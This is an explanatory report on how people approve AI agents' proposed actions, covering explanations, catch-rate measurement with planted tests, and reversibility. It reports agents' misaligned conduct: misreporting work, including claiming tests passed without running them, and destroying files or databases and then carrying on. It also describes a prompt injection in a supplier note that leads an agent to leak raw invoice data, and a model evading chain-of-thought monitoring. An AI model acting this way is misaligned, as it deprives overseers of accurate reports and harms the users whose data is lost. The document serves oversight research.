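AI critics are less useful against this kind of overstatement than their 99 percent score suggests. A critic that reads only the finished report may find nothing wrong, because the missing runs leave no sign in the text. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a larger test in which researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-written papers. The article also points to the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

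An approver who receives such a report should therefore ask for the complete record of runs, including the failed ones, and have someone independent repeat the main experiment. Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result themselves, which used up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. For the port plan, the economist can ask how many forecasts the system produced before choosing the one in the plan, and can rerun the forecasting model with different assumptions, but nobody can test the forecast by repeating the ten years the plan covers.

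## Explainability: what an approver must be told and be able to check

Most proposals are easier to judge than a ten-year port plan. With the right facts, the retailer's employee could judge the deletion of 40,000 customer records without special expertise. Suppose 9,000 of those customers bought something this year. The agent's one-line summary leaves this out, so the employee needs a better explanation. But "explanation" can mean an answer to any of four questions.

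| Question | An answer in the database case | How the employee could check it |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model work inside? | These parts of its neural network were active when it wrote the command | Only specialists with access to the model could |
| Why did the agent choose this action? | It took "old records" to mean old accounts | Reword the request and see whether the command changes |
| What will the action do? | It will delete 40,000 customers, 9,000 of whom bought something this year | Run the same selection without deleting anything |
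| Where did the materials come from? | The list was built from the account-opening dates | Follow the list back through the log |

An explanation can be good in three ways. It is plausible if it sounds right. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls it faithful if it includes every factor that mattered to the model's decision and correctly describes how they fit together. It is checkable if the approver can test it with reasonable effort, without relying on the agent's word.

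The explanation "I selected customers who have been inactive for seven years" is plausible but false. "I used the opening date because it was the first date in the table" may be faithful, but the employee can't easily confirm it. The figure of 9,000 recent buyers doesn't explain the selection, but the employee can check it in seconds and it is enough to justify a refusal.

For this decision, the employee therefore needs to be told, and be able to check, what the command will do and where the list came from. The agent's reason for the command is useful for correcting it afterwards. The reason matters more when the approver can't observe all the effects or suspects that the agent is pursuing another goal. In those cases, it must accurately reflect why the agent chose the command.

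An account of the model's inner workings would help least. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. An AI model had to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter another model's behavior, and it did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers trained a model to hide an odd habit, so they may still be useful for investigating a suspicious model.

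### A permitted step in a forbidden task

Sometimes an approver can't judge an action without knowing where its materials came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains planted instructions, which lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The user has already allowed it to send files and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoice rows, which the user had said not to send.

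To find out what approvers need to see in such cases, Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers one of four interfaces. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful proposals, for a total of 960.

| What the interface showed | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
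| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last interface showed the user's restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it showed a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The statement linked to the relevant log entries, but the participant had to decide whether the action violated the restriction.

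Approvals of harmful proposals fell by 30.8 points from the first interface to the last. Giving people more facts accounted for 22.5 points of that drop, and organizing the facts better accounted for the other 8.3. The effect of better organization is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the estimated reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

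People with the better interfaces also refused more harmless proposals, so general caution may explain some of the improvement. It doesn't explain all of it, because people also got better at telling harmful proposals from harmless ones. In the pooled figures, d′, which measures that ability, was about 1.3 with the short description and 1.8 with the consequence display.

The median decision also took about twice as long with the consequence display as with the short description, which would matter to a company whose approvers are already overloaded. The display did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful proposals with the display and the same number with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to convey such a chain.

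These percentages would probably differ at a real gate, because harmful proposals are much rarer there and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. The participants were also unpaid volunteers with nothing of their own at stake.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, whose agent operates a web browser and records its steps in a trace.

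In the first study, participants used the existing trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. The participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process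 looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still make a mistake such as copying the wrong price.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list of requirements and assumptions into the trace and linked each item to its evidence. Participants made 37 correct judgments out of 48 (77.1 percent) with the new display and 35 out of 48 (72.9 percent) with the ordinary trace. They took 230 seconds on average to reject a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.64.

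With so few people, the gain in speed could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is barely statistically significant. But the display could easily produce false confidence, because it put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as met in its own trace, even if the trace was wrong. Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by building their display from recorded events rather than the agent's account of them.

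### Checks that could not have found the fault

Even people who go beyond the summary may check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests missed, which gave 71 usable cases.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but only 35 cases produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In many of the others, participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work.

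One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would pass despite the defect, but one with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would expose it, because the code would return $50 instead of zero.

As with the convincing accounts discussed earlier, an approver learns nothing from a passed check if faulty code is as likely to pass as sound code. Participants seemed not to allow for this. In 34 of the 43 cases (79 percent) where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

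After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks targeted something that could go wrong. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement, and the defects varied in difficulty, from 8 percent fixed in the hardest task to 75 percent in the easiest.

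Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software could show what a passed test establishes and which requirements remain untested. For the retailer, it might display "Not checked: whether these customers are still active". The employee would then know what to look at next, which they could not learn from "all checks passed".

### Whether written reasoning shows the real reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An approver who wants to know why an agent proposed something may be able to read this reasoning, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.

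Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took to add 36 and 59. The model relied partly on a shortcut, a kind of memorized table for adding numbers of about that size. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The description was plausible and would have given the right answer, but it left out the shortcut.

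In other experiments, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Barez and colleagues note that such tests can overstate the problem. Newer models have since replaced both.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody plants a hint. Karvonen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked the small model Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning attributed this to the show's popularity. The choice depended more on the show's position at the top of the list. When the researchers moved it to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

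This kind of experiment is a practical way to check a stated reason. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete automated investigation, with 5 to 15 such changes, at one or two dollars. An investigation takes too long to run for each of sixty requests in an afternoon, but a company could use the method to test an agent before relying on its explanations.

Written reasoning may deserve more trust on difficult tasks. A model can add two numbers without writing anything down, so any reasoning it does write has little effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that models trained to reason are more faithful than others, though "far from perfect".

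But the newest models need written reasoning for fewer tasks. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) says OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

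OpenAI also found that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. An approver may therefore have less to worry about with the newer model, but may also be less likely to learn about a problem from its reasoning.

Developers don't yet publish enough to settle how faithful their models are. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which reasoning can mislead, each of which needs its own test:

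- The model may settle on an answer first and then justify it. Researchers can test for this by planting a hint and seeing whether the model mentions it.
- The act of writing may help the model compute, while the words don't describe the computation. Researchers can alter the text and see whether the answer changes.
- The model may hide information in its choice of words. Researchers can paraphrase the text and see whether performance drops.

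As of October 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reported a full set of such tests. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models.

An approver should therefore read an agent's reasoning for signs of problems. If the agent writes that it is guessing which column to use, the approver has good reason to stop the deletion. In Epoch AI's test, too, a model's working record revealed more than its report did. But finding nothing suspicious in the reasoning is a much weaker reason to approve, whether the approver reads it or an AI model does so in the approver's place.

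### Whether reports match the log

Approvers often see an agent's own report of its work instead of its reasoning. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares such reports with the logs in a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The logs are a better record because the surrounding software writes them, not the agent.

On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. That isn't surprising in itself, since a typical session had 59 actions, a typical report made four claims, and mentioning every action would make a report as long as the log.

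Agents' reports tended to match what they had done when they followed their stated plans. More worryingly, when agents departed from their plans, their reports shifted toward describing the plan. Suppose the retailer's agent plans to select customers by their last purchase, finds that column empty and uses the opening date instead. Its report may then describe the selection the employee approved rather than the one it made.

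Some reports also contained claims that the log didn't support. In one, the agent wrote "All tests pass", but it had only searched the test files, not run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't estimate how common such claims are, because the AI model they used to judge the claims agreed poorly with human annotators.

Newer models seem to summarize their work more honestly. Digital Applied (2026) reports from Anthropic's system card that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code 4.6 percent of the time in a test, compared with 65.2 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6. But even an honest summary can leave out the step that matters, so software should take the facts for an approval request from the log or database wherever it can.

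### Making checks cheaper

By 2021, experiments had shown that an AI system's explanations could make people rely on it too much, although researchers had hoped they would help people catch more of its mistakes. Hossain and colleagues conclude from this earlier work that explanations can increase overreliance unless they make the answer easier to verify.

A simple calculation shows why cost matters so much:

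value of a check = chance that the proposal is harmful × chance that the check exposes the harm × damage avoided

Suppose 1 percent of deletion requests are harmful and each harmful one would cost the retailer $10,000. A check that always exposed the harm would be worth $100 per request. If the employee's time costs $60 an hour, a sensible employee would not spend an hour reading a long log that reveals the problem half the time, because that check is worth only $50. Reading the number of recent buyers takes perhaps ten seconds, which costs about 17 cents. Even if it exposed only one harmful deletion in a hundred, it would be worth $1 per request.

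A good explanation therefore makes a check easier or more likely to expose the harm. A well-written justification from the agent may do neither. It may even lead the employee to believe that the chance of harm is lower than 1 percent, and so to see less reason to check, although the risk hasn't changed.

The approver also has to be able to interpret the result, so cheap checks help less with a port plan than with customer records.

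### What every summary leaves out

The most serious objection to all this is that any summary leaves something out, and the harm may lie in what its designer omitted. The better the summary looks, the less reason the approver has to search further. The retailer's display includes recent buyers only because a designer thought of them. If 300 other customers have valid warranties, the display may not mention them.

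Hossain and colleagues accept much of this and call the consequence statement "a new point of trust". In a separate test without human participants, the software that traces the origin of files missed seven of 120 violations and reported another six as unknown. When part of the log was missing, it caught 64 percent of the violations that build up over several steps, down from 86 percent. Hossain and colleagues have not tested what happens when the summary is wrong. They say the next study should show people deliberately mistaken summaries and measure how many they catch.

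Showing the approver everything doesn't solve the problem either, because important facts are easy to miss among the hundreds in a long log. Participants who had the full log still approved about a third of the harmful proposals. Since every display leaves out some facts or makes them hard to find, the approver needs an easy way to check the underlying information. Hossain and colleagues propose linking every claim to its evidence and marking where information is missing. The retailer could also let the employee run their own searches of the 40,000 records.

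Reading a few randomly chosen complete records can reveal some faults that no designer anticipated. If the display left out the 9,000 recent buyers, an employee who opened 20 random records would have a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one of them (1 − 0.775²⁰). The chance of seeing at least one of the 300 customers with warranties would be only 14 percent.

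## Measurability: knowing what a proposal did and how often the gate fails

If the employee overlooks the 300 customers with valid warranties and approves the deletion, the retailer may not learn of the mistake until one of those customers brings in a broken washing machine. Measurability requires the proposal to state in advance what will change, by how much and by when, so that someone can compare the result with the prediction. It also requires that the company be able to estimate how often the gate catches bad proposals and how often it rejects good ones.

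A company can meet one demand without the other. The retailer might know exactly what yesterday's deletion did but not how many harmful deletions its approvers let through in a year. Both demands differ from the economists' "measurability gap" described earlier, which is the gap between the work agents can do cheaply and the work people can afford to verify.

### Stating the result in advance

It is hard to tell whether a proposal to "remove old records and speed up the database" has failed, because it includes no result that anyone could check. The agent could instead predict that by six this evening, 31,000 listed accounts will be gone, an average customer search will take one second instead of four, and the number of customers who bought something this year will be unchanged. The last figure is the most useful for safety, because a drop would reveal that active customers' records had been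 deleted.

The retailer should take the starting figures from the database, not the agent, and record them before the deletion. It also has to rule out other explanations. If an engineer installs a faster server the same evening, searches will speed up regardless of what the agent deletes.

Later results also provide evidence about the gate, because harm that turns up after an approval means the gate failed to catch a problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies collect such evidence on the code and analyses that AI systems produce for them. For a random sample of outputs, a company would record what kind of human review each one had, what defects people found, when they found them and how serious the defects were. It could then compare defect rates at different levels of review.

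That comparison can mislead. If a company reviews its riskiest code most closely, that code may have more defects than code nobody read, even though the review helps. Chan and colleagues add that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and that some defects are discovered only long after publication.

### What an approval rate hides

The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, but almost nothing about the catch rate can be inferred from it. For example, two approvers might each judge 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are harmful.

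| | Careful approver | Careless approver |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals refused | 90 of 100 (90%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Harmless proposals refused | 198 of 9,900 (2%) | 287 of 9,900 (2.9%) |
| Misses | 10 | 90 |
| Approval rate | 97.1% | 97.0% |

The careless approver lets through nine times as many harmful proposals, yet has a slightly lower approval rate. The formula shows why:

approval rate = 1 − base rate × catch rate − (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

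With a base rate of 1 percent, raising the catch rate from zero to 100 percent lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point, which a small change in needless refusals can hide. Anthropic's reported 97 percent approval rate for Claude Code would fit either approver in the table.

The company could have experts recheck a random sample of approvals. But the careful approver's 9,712 approvals contain only 10 misses, so a sample of 300 would include none of them about 73 percent of the time.

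*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends tracking the age of the queue, the approvals per hour, the time spent on each request, how often reviewers overrule the system, and the share of planted errors they detect. The first four can show that reviewers are overloaded, but only the last directly measures whether they catch harm.

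### Planted tests and airport screening

In a seeded test, a company places a proposal it knows is harmful among real ones to see whether the approver refuses it. The proposal has no effect if approved. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers worked this way. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, in which software adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners see more threats than they otherwise would, get regular feedback and receive a score.

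Under European Union rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The United States has a similar system. Airport security directors check the scores every month and send screeners who fall below a target for more training, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO (2016) also found that software problems had kept airports from submitting all their results to the national database, which limited what the screening agency could learn from them.

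Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of the projected threats. They then had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. About a third looked unrealistic, because the weapon was in an odd position or somewhere no attacker would have put it, as with a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent when the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 percent when it was projected into a bag.

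Unrealistic images are generally easier to spot, so the 88 percent probably overstates how many real weapons the screeners would catch. The scores are more trustworthy for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected images also tend to do well on a separate certification test.

Undercover tests have given far worse results. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that investigators posing as passengers got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, the metal detector sounded an alarm, but the search that followed missed a fake bomb taped to the investigator's back. Fortune (2017) cited a source who put the failure rate in a later round of tests at around 80 percent.

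These tests covered the whole checkpoint, including machines and body searches, and the testers knew the procedures in detail. Catch rates of 88 percent and 4 percent can both be accurate because they come from different kinds of test. A company that tests its approval gate only with obvious dangers will get a high rate like the 88 percent.

At the retailer, the program that carries out deletions could occasionally show the administrator a false list with a hidden mark that makes the program discard any approval. Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying past cases. Reviewers would first judge them with plenty of time, and the company would then compare those judgments with what approvers catch under a normal workload.

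### How many tests are enough

Suppose the approvers refuse all 100 planted proposals. Their true miss rate, m, may still be above zero, because the chance of a perfect result in n independent tests is (1 − m)ⁿ. If m is 3 percent, approvers would get a perfect result in 100 tests about 5 percent of the time. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that fits the result at 95 percent confidence:

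(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3 / n

A gate with no misses in 100 tests could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3 percent. With no misses in 300 tests, that limit falls to about 1 percent. Drug researchers use the same "rule of 3" when a side effect has not appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

Showing that a gate is bad takes far fewer tests. If the 70 undercover tests were a fair sample, three catches imply a true catch rate below about 11 percent at the same confidence.

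Scores for individual approvers are less reliable. An approver who catches 90 percent of harmful proposals on average and gets 20 tests a month will score 80 percent or lower in about 13 percent of months. A company that retrains everyone who falls to that level will retrain some of its good approvers.

Collecting 300 tests also takes time. If an approver judges 22 real proposals an hour and the company plants one test for every 50 of them, the company needs about 85 eight-hour days. Ten approvers would finish in under nine days, but the combined figure could hide one who approves everything. A retailer that plants one list a month would need 25 years. It would do better to give the administrator a batch of cases in one afternoon, even though the administrator would know they were tests.

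Once the company has a catch rate, it can estimate how many real harmful proposals got through:

estimated misses = real harmful proposals caught × (1 − catch rate) / catch rate

For the careful approver in the table, this gives 90 × 0.1 / 0.9 = 10 misses, and for the careless one 10 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 90. But the estimate is right only if real harmful proposals are as hard to catch as planted ones. If an approver catches 90 percent of planted proposals but only 60 percent of real harmful ones, 90 catches mean 60 misses, although the estimate would be 10.

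Planting tests also changes the failure rate being measured, because it makes harmful proposals more common and so easier to catch. If one real proposal in 1,000 is harmful and the company plants one test for every 50 real proposals, approvers see harmful proposals about 20 times as often as before. They may catch more of them but also refuse more harmless ones. The better detection is welcome, but it may disappear if the company stops the tests.

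### Harms that nobody plants

Planted proposals test approvers only on the kinds of harm that somebody has thought of. Suppose a fifth of the real harmful proposals are of other kinds, and approvers catch 99 percent of the familiar kinds but only 10 percent of the others. The true catch rate is about 81 percent (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.1), but the tests will show 99 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly warns that finding no side effects in a drug trial means little unless the researchers looked thoroughly.

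Testers don't always cover even known dangers. GAO's 2019 audit *Aviation Security* examined two Transportation Security Administration offices that run undercover tests. One office chose its scenarios largely by professional judgment, without consulting the agency's assessment of the most serious threats.

To find unfamiliar harms, a company can instruct an AI agent to get harmful actions past the gate in a sealed-off copy of its systems, and count how many the gate stops. Chan and colleagues propose such experiments for AI research. The agent may try something that nobody had listed, although it may behave differently in an artificial setting. Experts can also examine a few randomly chosen approvals in full, which doesn't depend on a list of known dangers. They will find few harmful actions that the gate missed, but even one of a new kind gives the company an example to plant in later tests.

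### Tests that people recognize

For the 2019 audit, GAO analyzed the results of about 15,600 undercover tests. Local airport staff and testers from TSA headquarters had used the same scenarios, but checkpoint screeners caught more of the local tests. GAO's visits suggested that screeners could sometimes tell when a local test was happening. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during a test. At another, a screener said that colleagues often knew about a test because officials always used the same bag.

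The second TSA office tests more carefully. It tests several checkpoints at once and then leaves, because word of the testing spreads quickly. Before testing begins, it also decides which results to exclude, so that nobody can drop inconvenient ones later.

Just as screeners might recognize a familiar bag, approvers might recognize a test because the customer is called Jane Test or because a suspicious request always arrives on Monday. Approvers who know that some requests are tests, but not which ones, may read all of them more carefully. If they can tell which ones are tests, their scores overstate how well they protect the company. Riz à Porta and colleagues also worry that screeners may learn to look for signs of a projected image instead of signs of a weapon.

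### Who decides what is harmful

A catch rate depends on who decides which proposals are harmful. Turan had three AI personas, which were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, judge the same 125 agent actions. The usual measure of agreement, kappa, corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

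A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The three personas together reached 0.52, and pairs of them ranged from 0.42 to 0.71. The pragmatic persona judged 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45.

Such differences can greatly change a catch rate. Suppose an approver stops exactly the 38 actions that the pragmatic persona did not consider safe, and the cautious persona objects to those and 42 more. The approver's catch rate is 100 percent by the pragmatic standard and 47.5 percent (38 of 80) by the cautious one.

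Human annotators agreed much more closely in Yan's study, but they were answering an easier question. Three people read descriptions of 120 software tools and labeled what each tool could do. Kappa was 0.89 both for whether a tool handled sensitive data and for whether it affected anything beyond the user's environment. A related measure was 0.88 for the type of action. It is easier to agree that a tool can delete files than that a particular deletion would be a mistake. Neither study measured how well people agree about harmful actions, so these figures don't show that people agree about harm more than AI personas do.

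If a company plants only proposals that all its judges consider harmful, the score is easy to interpret but leaves out the doubtful cases, where approvers most need good judgment. The company could also plant doubtful cases and report those results separately. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, so its results shouldn't be read as a miss rate for ordinary work.

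### When the measure becomes the target

Critics of such metrics argue that people judged by a number work to improve the number. An approver whose bonus depends on the catch rate can reach 100 percent by refusing everything, while one whose bonus depends on speed can approve everything. The same applies to the results a proposal promises, so if the retailer judges its agent only by search times, deleting loyal customers' records will look like a success.

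The TSA regularly reported local test results to the White House budget office as a measure of performance. Those results overstated how well screeners did at checkpoints, even without evidence that anyone manipulated them. The agency later based managers' annual evaluations partly on how closely local results matched those from headquarters. This gives managers a reason to keep tests secret, but they can meet the criterion without their screeners catching any more weapons.

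A good measurement is also useless if nobody acts on it. TSA inspectors submitted nine weaknesses to a formal repair process set up in 2015. GAO found that the process had not resolved any of them by September 2018.

AI systems can also learn to raise a score without doing the task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes how to detect this by planting questions whose official answers are deliberately wrong. A system that gives the official answer may have had access to the answer key. But a system that cheats selectively may avoid the planted questions, and a system that isn't cheating can give the same wrong answer by mistake, so the test needs its own detection and false-alarm rates. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping safety monitors' scores out of agents' training, because agents might learn to evade the monitors.

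These are good reasons not to reward anyone for a single score, but a company that stops measuring its gate will still have other targets. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers largely judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight separately. Without a catch rate, managers would see how much time the gate takes but not what it prevents.

To make a score harder to game, the company can report catch rates and false alarms together, have someone outside the approvers' team write the tests, and keep some of the tests secret. Anthropic did this when the safety company Apollo Research attacked its auto mode. After Anthropic fixed the weaknesses that Apollo reported, Apollo tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught,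 so the fixes also worked on attacks that Apollo had not reported.

### Slow and scattered harms

Secret tests don't help with harms that nobody records. If a deletion erases $2 in loyalty points from each of 40,000 customers, the total loss is $80,000, but few customers will complain about $2. The retailer might approve similar deletions every month and still report an excellent catch rate. Metrics can make this worse if they lead managers to focus on failures that are quick and easy to count.

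Comparison groups can reveal some of these harms. The retailer could first delete the records of a random half of the customers on the list, then compare complaints and sales in the two halves after six months. A loss too small to notice in one customer may show up in an average over 20,000. This works only if the retailer records the right data and the harm appears within six months. When the retailer approves the deletion, it also has to name someone to make the comparison, or the date may pass without anyone checking.

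The finance ministry can't do this with its port plan, because the country has only one coast. It can set interim targets, such as construction costs and signed shipping contracts by year three, but the plan could meet them all and still leave the coast poorer. By the time the ministry can measure the effect on incomes, the small ports may have been closed for years.

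## Reversibility: when a wrong approval can be undone

If the port plan fails, the finance ministry could reopen the small ports, but it would have to dredge the harbors again and persuade fishing families to come back, and it would still owe the money for the large port. Most wrong approvals can likewise be only partly undone. Reversibility is the degree to which someone can restore an earlier state, at a bearable cost and before the harm spreads beyond repair. Calling an action reversible therefore means little unless we specify who can restore what, at what cost and how soon.

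*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever acted can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A retailer that deletes its customer records but has a full backup meets the first condition. It fails the second if only its cloud provider can load the backup, and the third if the deletion triggered a farewell email to every customer.

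These conditions are hard to judge in advance. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools into five classes, from those that change nothing to those that send information to outsiders. One of them reviewed 148 of these draft ratings with AI help; 75 of the reviewer's ratings matched the drafts and 67 were higher. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it.

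An approver cannot rely on the agent's own opinion of whether an action can be undone. After Replit's agent deleted a live database in 2025, it told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin then recovered the data manually. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make reversibility clearer. A useful request to the approver might read, "You can undo this yourself until six on Sunday, but after that only the cloud provider can."

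### The time test

A wrong approval is reversible in practice only if

time to notice + time to repair < time until the harm is beyond repair

The deadline on the right varies enormously.

| Approved action | Who can undo it | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | The owner, from a saved copy | When the last copy expires |
| Sending a message | The sender, if the mail program holds it back briefly | When somebody reads it |
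| Making a bank transfer | The banks, sometimes only if the recipient agrees | When the recipient has moved the money on |
| Publishing a model's weights | Nobody, once others have copies | After the first download |
| An action that kills someone | Nobody | At once |

If the retailer keeps backups for 30 days, it can restore a deleted file only if someone notices the deletion within that time. The recipient of a fraudulent bank transfer may empty the account within minutes, so even an attentive customer can be too late to recover the money. Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run the model. The company can delete the weights from its own server but not from other people's computers. After a death, a court can award the family money, but this doesn't reverse the death.

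### Asking first or undoing later

When an action passes the time test, a company can let the agent act and repair the occasional mistake. Whether this is cheaper than asking first depends on a few numbers:

cost of undoing later = chance of harm × (share noticed in time × repair cost + share not noticed in time × damage)

cost of asking first = review cost + chance of harm × (1 − catch rate) × damage

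Suppose 1 percent of an agent's actions are harmful, and each harmful action does $10,000 of damage unless someone repairs it in time, which costs $200. A review costs $5, and reviewers catch half of the harmful actions. If people notice 95 percent of errors in time, relying on later repair costs an average of $6.90 per action, while reviewing each action first costs $55.

The $55 cost applies only if the company cannot undo the harm its reviewers miss. If it can, reviewing actions as well as undoing errors costs $8.45. This is still more than the $6.90 cost of undoing errors without review, because a $5 review prevents only $3.45 of expected loss. Of the $6.90, $5 comes from the one error in twenty that nobody notices in time, so the company would gain more from better alerts than from cheaper repairs.

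If nothing can be undone, acting without asking costs $100 per action, and asking first costs $55. With the 13.6 percent catch rate of Anthropic's testers, asking first costs $91.40. That is still less than $100, but more than 86 percent of the harm gets through. For irreversible actions, a weak gate is a poor substitute for a rule that forbids the action or a design that makes it reversible.

Adding a review to an undo option is worthwhile when fewer than about 92 percent of errors are noticed in time to undo them. If reviewers catch only 13.6 percent of errors, that threshold falls to about 65 percent. These figures are based on averages, so they suit thousands of small actions. A company that could be bankrupted by a single loss should be more cautious.

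A gate that lets reversible actions through may not reduce approval requests in practice, though in principle it should. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded harmless runs of AI agents. Their gate would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler gate that distinguished only reading from writing. Saving a copy first would have made only one of those approvals unnecessary.

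### How agents' mistakes with files turned out

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. They analyzed the impact of 207 that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the outcome was known, 40 percent of the losses were permanent, 29 percent took substantial effort to repair and 31 percent were easy to repair.

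In the reports that showed when the user noticed the harm, 83 percent of users noticed immediately, 10 percent later and 8 percent never. Late discovery therefore probably explains few of the permanent losses. More often there was no copy to restore, as with personal documents that had no backup or code not yet saved to the project's history. In 42 percent of reports the harm reached beyond the project folder, and a project's history usually doesn't protect anything outside that folder.

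The agents did little to help people notice the problem. In 68 percent of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

These percentages don't show how often agents destroy files, or what share of all their mistakes is permanent. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they quickly restored, so the 40 percent is too high an estimate for everyday errors. Harm that nobody noticed is also mostly missing from public reports.

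### Two deleted databases

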